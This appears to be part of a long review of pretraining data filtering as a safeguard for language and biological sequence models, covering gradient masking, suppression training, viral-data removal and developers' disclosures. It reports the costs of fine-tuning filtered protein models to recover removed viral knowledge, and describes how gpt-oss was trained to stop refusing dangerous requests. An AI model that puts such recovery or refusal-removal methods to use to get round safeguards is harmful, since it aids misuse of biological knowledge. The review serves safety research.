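*Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025) presents selective gradient masking, a method for gathering unwanted knowledge into a reserved part of the network. The method treats each document according to its label.

| Document | Parts used for prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Reserved part only |
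| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| No confident label | Whole network | Whole network |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates labelling mistakes because the network soon starts using the reserved weights to process the unwanted subject, so even an unlabelled document on that subject mostly changes those weights.

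The researchers measured this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved part, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. With plain filtering, the model would have learned Spanish from all 144 million tokens.

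A more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model and English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The team compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
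|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Gradient masking matched the strict filter while keeping more knowledge of neighbouring sciences. Training needed about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million, so the attacker had to supply two thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model had seen, which is close to teaching the subject from scratch.

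### Training against the removed text

A filter normally throws the unwanted documents away. *DETER*, a 2026 paper from the Swiss university EPFL, puts some of them to use. It removes the most medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus by tokens, and trains on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. In simplified form, an ordinary step changes the weights θ to

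θ − η∇L(kept text)

and a suppression step changes them to

θ + cη∇L(removed medical text)

Here L is the prediction error, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, η is the step size, and c sets the strength of the suppression. The next table shows how many tokens (in millions) from PubMed, a public archive of biomedical papers, each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

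| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter and RMU | Document filter and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the retraining needed by 20, with little loss of general ability. But that retraining still took only 2.09 million tokens, which is 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, or very roughly the text of a few hundred papers. Suppression's lead also shrank when the researchers measured performance on medical questions instead of the text of papers, and by the end of the longest attacks, the suppressed and token-filtered models answered the questions about equally well.

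These figures are far below the 85 million tokens that the weak filter withstood in the Wikipedia experiment, probably mainly because the attacker's target was easier to reach in *DETER*. The Wikipedia model had to predict the same kind of article that the unfiltered model had learned from. In *DETER*, the unfiltered model had learned mostly from web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by adapting to the style of scientific papers, without learning much medicine.

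Rathi and Radford also retrained on PubMed and likewise found document filtering less durable than *Deep Ignorance* might suggest. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering withstood only 1.5 times as much retraining as RMU, while token removal withstood 13 times as much. Rathi and Radford measured prediction error, whereas O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers. A figure such as "ten times as robust" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the subject, the measure and the attack.

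### Larger models and real hazards

The three studies that removed medicine or Wikipedia's biology could not measure dangerous abilities because their models were too small to have any. Medicine is also an odd stand-in for hazardous biology. It appears in so much ordinary writing that *DETER* cut a fifth of its corpus to remove it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found hazardous biology in a small share of documents, so the real target may be easier to filter out. However, tests of facts and prediction error are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone plan and carry out a project.

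The evidence on model size is mixed. Filtering reduced knowledge of the unwanted subject more in larger models, and the suppression lasted longer. But larger filtered models needed less retraining to recover it, as a share of their pretraining. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend toward stronger suppression could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through the filter or from text that a search tool finds.

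*Deep Ignorance* tested how models use supplied text by asking 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget set, each with and without its abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, but only until the researchers retrained the models.

That test made the task easier by always including the right abstract in the prompt. A model that searches the web has to find the right paper first, and may not know what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would contribute little. This is a good answer for a trained biologist but a weaker one for a novice, who may need the model to explain the results.

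The ability to use supplied text can be an advantage for a filtered model that stays on its developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of sensitive science for approved users only, so the company would not have to run two models. Rathi and Radford expect that a filtered model would have to reason at length about a subject it was not trained on, which would give a monitoring program more chances to detect this. Neither protection is available for an open-weight model, because its users control what text it receives and whether it is monitored.

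## Filtering viral data from biological sequence models

Data filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that learn from biological sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. Protein models train on millions of these strings, while genome models train on DNA, which has four letters. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2, a genome model, learns to predict the next letter much as a language model predicts the next word. The ESM family of protein models learns by filling in hidden letters. Scientists use such models to predict the effects of mutations, work out a protein's shape or design new proteins.

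These models are mostly much smaller than leading language models, and their developers usually release the weights, so users can retrain them cheaply.

### What ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

The largest version of ESM3, announced in 2024, has 98 billion parameters. According to Biohub's announcement, *ESM3*, its developers also released a 1.4-billion-parameter version for anyone to build on. They trained this open version without sequences unique to viruses and without proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed its ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

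The developers compared the open version with an unfiltered model trained with the same amount of computing. Both models ranked mutations by their effect, and the developers measured how well each ranking agreed with laboratory results (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). On viral proteins, filtering lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.17, about what a simple table of common amino-acid substitutions achieves. On other proteins, the score fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. Filtering made predictions of the shapes of viral proteins only slightly worse, so its apparent strength depended on the task.

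Evo 2 followed in February 2025, in versions of 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. The developers left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers as wanting to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

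Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses. According to ScienceBlog, when testers tried to get it to generate viral proteins, the developers judged the results "effectively random". This is weaker evidence for the effect of filtering than the ESM3 results, because the developers mainly compared Evo 2's performance on excluded and included viruses, and the excluded ones might be harder to predict anyway. Nobody has published an unfiltered Evo 2 to test whether filtering caused the difference.

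*Protein Set Transformer*, by contrast, describes a model built specifically for studying viruses, whose developers kept human viruses in the training data. They considered the risk low because only 0.2% of the training viruses infect humans, which they thought was too few to influence the model much. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Euronews (2026), said that developers had no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky and had to make their "best guess".

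### Five sizes of model, with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the most complete test of this safeguard in October 2026. They trained models from scratch on the design of ESM-2, ESM3's widely used predecessor, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one version on all the data and used up to four filters for the others. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of the corpus. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any closely related proteins in other organisms, or 4.8% of the corpus.

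The team tested how well the models filled in hidden amino acids, ranked mutations by their effect, and predicted which distant parts of a protein's chain touch when it folds. Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in hidden amino acids in viral proteins. It clearly weakened the other two abilities only in larger models. The losses in the table come from the filter that removed all viral proteins, and the costs are for undoing the broadest filter.

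| Parameters | Change in mutation score, viral proteins | Change in contact precision, viral proteins | Cost of restoring the fill-in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | No clear change | −1.6 points | About $1 |
| 650 million | −0.068 | −1.7 points | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | −2.8 points | $47–79 |

The losses grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the mutation score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, so filtering removed nearly two thirds of the gain from scale. For other proteins, the scores rose almost equally, by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. Filtering also slightly improved contact prediction for non-viral proteins in the two largest models.

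Most of the lost ability to fill in sequences was for proteins from human-infecting viruses, but the loss was concentrated in viruses that the team did not class as pathogens of concern. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the measured loss in the 3-billion-parameter model, and were also the family on which the unfiltered model performed best. Some other families showed almost no loss in mutation prediction. A filter can only remove abilities that the model would otherwise have had, and ESM-2 is weak on viruses to begin with. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, that ESM models handle viral proteins less well than cellular ones. A model that was better at viruses might lose more from filtering, and might also be more dangerous without it.

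Removing much more data made filtering only moderately more effective. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the prediction error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much, by 0.161 nats instead of 0.102. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and an increase of 0.161 means that the model gives the right amino acid about 15% less probability on average (e^−0.161 ≈ 0.85). The narrowest filter removed only about a thousandth of the data but still had a measurable effect, which casts some doubt on the reasoning behind *Protein Set Transformer*.

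### Undoing the filter

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. The largest model needed at most 24 exaFLOPs (24 × 10¹⁸ operations) to match the unfiltered model at filling in viral proteins, or about 20 hours on one high-end processor at $4 an hour. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining that model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, so undoing the filter took less than half a percent as much compute. Restoring its mutation score cost $16 to $23. The two smallest models had recovered by the first check, after less than 15 cents of training.

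The recovered models also scored within 0.005 of unfiltered ones after the team trained both further on laboratory measurements. Retraining made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but it improved them far more on viral ones.

Further training on measurements of non-viral proteins restored part of the filtered model's ability. It closed 63% of the original gap in viral mutation scores, but only 33% on a separate set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so a gap remained between the two models. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on Wikipedia text restored nothing to the filtered language models. Measurements of other proteins are much closer to the missing subject than Wikipedia text is, so the filtered protein model probably learned some of the recovered ability anew from related data.

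The team used one model design and trained each model only once, for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have increased it further. They tried only one kind of attack, and attacks that need fewer resources may exist. They measured skill with viral proteins, which differs from the ability to cause harm, and no accepted test connects the two.

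Earlier evidence from genome models supported the same conclusion but was less complete. Black and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on a small set of human viruses. On viruses it had not seen, its perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55, compared with 3.73 for a control model retrained on viruses of bacteria. The difference from the control was not statistically significant. The retrained model also predicted one worrying property of an unseen virus slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 where guessing gives 0.5 and a specialised tool gets 0.8. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that genome models could quickly regain some excluded knowledge, and that a simple linear classifier could read useful signals already present in their internal activations.

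### Why language models seemed to resist longer

Filtering looked much more durable in the language models of O'Brien and colleagues, which withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining. The contrast arises mostly because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with weaker safeguards, whereas Maiwald and colleagues estimated the cost of recovery. They estimate that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, less than the most expensive recovery of a protein model. They did not apply unlearning or any other safeguard to their protein models, so nobody knows whether filtering would outperform the alternatives there too.

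Price aside, there are reasons to expect biological models to be easier to restore. Researchers have directly tested only one of these, size, and only within families of models. Larger protein models cost more to restore. A 4.6-fold increase in size, from 650 million to 3 billion parameters, raised the cost by a factor of 3 to 6. If cost kept growing in proportion to size, a model as large as the biggest ESM3 would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,600 to restore. This is a long extrapolation from single training runs, but it suggests that size alone would not stop a determined group.

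The larger protein models also needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share. The two trends are not strictly comparable, because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model size on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text.

The availability of the missing data may matter more. Public databases label protein sequences with the organism's name, so the viral ones are easy to find. Text suitable for restoring a language model is harder to collect, as O'Brien and colleagues argued, though neither team measured the expense of collecting the data. Maiwald and colleagues tested a partial shortage by leaving retroviruses out of the retraining data, and the model's performance on the other viral families recovered with about the same amount of retraining.

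The task may also be narrower. A protein model does much the same thing with every protein, and it has already learned a great deal about how proteins work before retraining begins. A language model that lacks knowledge of a scientific field has to learn many separate facts and how to use them in answers. The partial recovery from non-viral measurements fits this explanation. But filtering out some viral families had little effect on the model's performance on others, which counts against it because it means that knowledge of one family does not transfer freely to the next. Nobody has run a proper test, which would need models of similar size, equally complete data for retraining and a comparable measure of success.

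### Restricting access to the data

If retraining is inexpensive but requires the missing data, governments could try to control the data. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, the 1975 meeting where scientists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) proposed limiting access to a narrow set of pathogen data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) set out a scheme with five Biosecurity Data Levels.

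| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below (no restrictions) |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses of animals, plants and other eukaryotes |
| 2 | How viruses spread among animals or cross between species |
| 3 | What makes viruses dangerous to people |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms |

Most biological data would stay at level 0. Higher levels would bring stricter controls, such as records of who used the data and limits on how much a person can download. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would send their programs to a secure computer and receive only checked results. Health researchers in England and the United States already work with patients' records this way, though seldom to train large models. A model trained on the secure computer with very hazardous data would have to stay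 there, so its makers could not publish its weights.

The scheme covers newly created data, so it would not have prevented the recoveries by Maiwald and colleagues, who used sequences that are already public. It could matter more for new measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour. These are scarcer, and in their proposal Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues treat them as the greater risk. They acknowledge that this ranking is an assumption, and that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. The protein study offers them some support, since its models needed data from a viral family to perform well on that family. Maiwald and Oliver Crook, who both worked on that study, also helped write the proposal.

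Supporters disagree about how far controls should reach. Yassif, of the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, favours tiered controls but considers it an open question whether they should cover only human pathogens or a wider range of data. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) argues for managed access partly because American biological data are scattered and hard to combine, so a common system could help researchers as well as protect the data.

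Advocates of open science object that such controls would delay useful research. In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis (2025) call policy that starts from risk reactive and want governments to invest in the benefits as well. Those benefits include work on viruses. According to the ESM3 announcement, two companies retrained an earlier ESM model on COVID-19 proteins and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization named them. Retraining an open model on viral data can therefore serve public health, even though it can also be used to get around a filter.

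*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines what the five levels would have meant in the first weeks of the pandemic, when laboratories depended on sharing data quickly. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem by proposing to lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. But someone would first have to recognise the outbreak as significant, and scientists preparing for a virus that had not yet spread would still need permission.

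## What developers disclose about filtering their released models

The developers of ESM3 published a comparison of their filtered protein model with an unfiltered one. Developers of language models have disclosed less. They usually publish a system card, model card or technical report with each release, describing the model's design, tests and safeguards, but these documents often contain only a sentence or two on filtering. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues complained that some developers reported filtering for safety but none described the method, the amount of data removed or the effect on the model's abilities.

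Those three items are a fair test of a disclosure. They matter most for open-weight models, whose users can remove many other safeguards.

### OpenAI's filter for weapons knowledge

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 reported filtering for sexual text, which C4's word list also targeted. The company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported filtering the training data of two open-weight models for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, that target material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The passages on filtering do not explain how the filters work or how much they removed.

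Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals would not lower its scores, and expected it to do better than gpt-oss in biology. It did not, and they concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect.

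A company has little reason to invent such an unflattering result, but the result is a weak test of the CBRN filter. The two models differed in other ways, and Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data had passed through the same filter. Halving is also a mild treatment. If ten documents contain a fact and a developer drops each with probability 1/2, the chance of losing all ten is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The filters in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, were meant to catch every document on the subject.

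### Testing gpt-oss after harmful fine-tuning

In the OpenAI study, Wallace and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what an attacker could do with the released weights. They assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which cut its refusals to near zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity.

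OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of four internal biology tests and below it on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models scored about the same. Retraining hardly improved the model's cybersecurity scores, and no version could complete a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High, and the company released gpt-oss.

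The study provides much less evidence about the data filter. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from the browser, which can supply text that a filter has withheld. The team also did not try training the model on the removed documents, which is the most direct attack on the filter. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this might have raised the model's abilities further. They also suggest that adding biology data might not bring quick gains, since halving it had lowered performance so little. That is plausible for general biology, but the halving result is weak evidence about the CBRN text.

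OpenAI invited SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to critique the fine-tuning method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. Their review covered the fine-tuning attack, not the accuracy of the data filter.

OpenAI also based its decision to release gpt-oss on a comparison with open-weight models that were already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 scored close to gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 were released during the study. The team had not retrained any of the three, so it probably underestimated their abilities. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added only a little to the one before.

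### Google's Gemma and Reflection's Beam

Google's descriptions of its open-weight Gemma models are vaguer. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. It also lists safety policies on topics ranging from hate speech to dangerous instructions, and the filter could have covered any of these.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) is a little more specific. The company filtered the pretraining data so that the model would produce fewer "unwanted or unsafe utterances" and recite less of its training text. It also removed certain personal information and other sensitive data to protect privacy. The word "utterances" suggests that Google was concerned with how the model talks, and filtering for that purpose gave little lasting protection in the tests by O'Brien and colleagues. These passages do not mention weapons,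 but their wording is too vague to establish that Google left weapons-related text in the data.

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model from the company Reflection. The introduction mentions filtering "harmful content", and a more detailed passage says the developers removed duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material. They plan to add detection tailored to individual harms in the future, which implies that Beam's data did not go through a dedicated weapons filter.

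Reflection also wanted the model to learn a lot of science. Science, mathematics and engineering text supplied 24% of Beam's training tokens, and Beam was trained on this text 2.1 times on average. Beam came first among 13 open-weight models on a test of laboratory knowledge about pathogens that experts had selected for their potential use as weapons. It scored 61%, compared with a reference score of 31% for expert biologists. The ranking means little, since only one percentage point separated the top five. But the larger gpt-oss was also among the 13, and the lowest score was 48.3%, so a model trained with a weapons filter can evidently still answer many questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens.

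Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological risk "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially increase the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues had warned that this kind of comparison could hide a gradual rise in risk. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that a determined user could train most of those refusals away.

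The table sets out what the developers' accounts of data filtering contain.

| Model | Material named | Method | Amount removed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2024) | Harmful content in general | Not described | Not given | Not given |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Hazardous knowledge, especially in biology | Filters reused from GPT-4o; several biology datasets halved | Given only for the halved datasets | Rough comparison with o4-mini |
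| Gemma 4 (2026) | Unsafe utterances, personal and other sensitive data | Not described | Not given | Not given |
| Beam (2026) | Sexual content, personal data, duplicates | Automated filtering | Given only for duplicates | Not given |

### Whether the complaint still holds

The complaint by O'Brien and colleagues still largely holds for these models, though gpt-oss is a partial exception. Anthropic reported the method and measured effect of its August 2025 experiment, but that experiment used models trained for research.

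A company's statement that it filtered its data is reasonable evidence that it ran some filter and shows what it was worried about at the time, but it is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge the filter targeted. The type of filter is often unclear. Stranisci and Hardmeier found eight strategies for removing harmful text in the reports they surveyed, so "filtered" could mean anything from a list of rude words to a trained classifier. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a company may filter without mentioning it.

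O'Brien and colleagues attribute the secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. A developer that discloses what it removed also reveals some of what it had collected, which could help a publisher looking for grounds to sue. These explanations come from an outside laboratory, and companies may have other reasons.

Publishing a filter could also help people misuse the material it was meant to remove. LAION had faced this problem with its illegal links. O'Brien and colleagues could be fairly open about their filter only because it targeted proxy knowledge. OpenAI's researchers described their attack on gpt-oss only in outline to avoid helping attackers.

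None of this is a good reason to withhold totals and error rates. An attacker or a copyright lawyer would learn almost nothing from the fact that a filter removed 2% of a corpus with 90% recall. Competition is also an unconvincing explanation in Beam's case, because Reflection published a great deal about how it selected data. *Beam Model Technical Report* traces the reduction of the company's web text, excluding non-English text, from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion. It gives a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5% for a program that discards blank scanned pages, but no such figures for the filter for sexual content. Perhaps nobody measured that filter's accuracy, because a developer is more likely to notice the computing wasted on blank pages.

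Builders of open corpora have shown that measuring the effects of filtering is practical. *Dolma* reports that its filter for documents with many email addresses, phone numbers or similar details removed only 0.001% of documents. It also describes training 1.2-billion-parameter models to check how its content filters affected performance.

### The censorship objection

Secrecy is a problem for another reason too. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods used to make models safe are equally useful for censorship, because the methods don't determine what counts as harmful. They call a disputed removal misuse only if it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful people or companies at the expense of users.

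Most of Ball and Hackemann's evidence on data filtering comes from China. Citing the Financial Times, they describe Chinese companies that remove politically "problematic" text from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper was also building a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Some Western models also give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese. Ball and Hackemann attribute this to the government's influence over the Chinese text available for training.

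Filtering would appeal to a censor. When a model refuses a request, the user learns that the subject is off limits and may get around the refusal with a clever prompt. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that such workarounds safeguard freedom, much like software for bypassing internet censorship. But a clever prompt can't draw out knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wanted filtered models to resist retraining on dangerous biology, and the same resistance would make a political filter harder to undo.

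One answer is that censors have easier tools. Ball and Hackemann themselves say that filtering takes far more computing than the alternatives and requires access to the whole training process, whereas a company can change a model's hidden instructions in moments. A government can also ban foreign models. Another answer is that courts and constitutions in liberal democracies limit this kind of abuse. Ball and Hackemann reply that many countries have no comparable law on AI, and that the US constitution may even protect a company that slants its own model.

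Filtering is also limited because it works best on rare facts, as with hazardous knowledge. A famous massacre appears in histories, news reports and memoirs in many languages, so a censor would have to remove nearly all of these accounts. The arrest of a little-known activist would be much easier to remove, as would almost anything in a language whose publications the government already controls.

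Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, because models without safeguards can help criminals and have been linked to suicides. They also want a range of competing models, and want developers to disclose their policies and data, at least to independent auditors. The EU's code of practice already lets regulators request some of this information.

Disclosure is of little use where the state is the censor, so Ball and Hackemann also call for tests for suppressed information that don't need the developer's help. Such tests could show that a model contains less information about one government's critics than about another's. Finding the cause would be harder, since someone may have filtered the information out or few people may have written about the subject.
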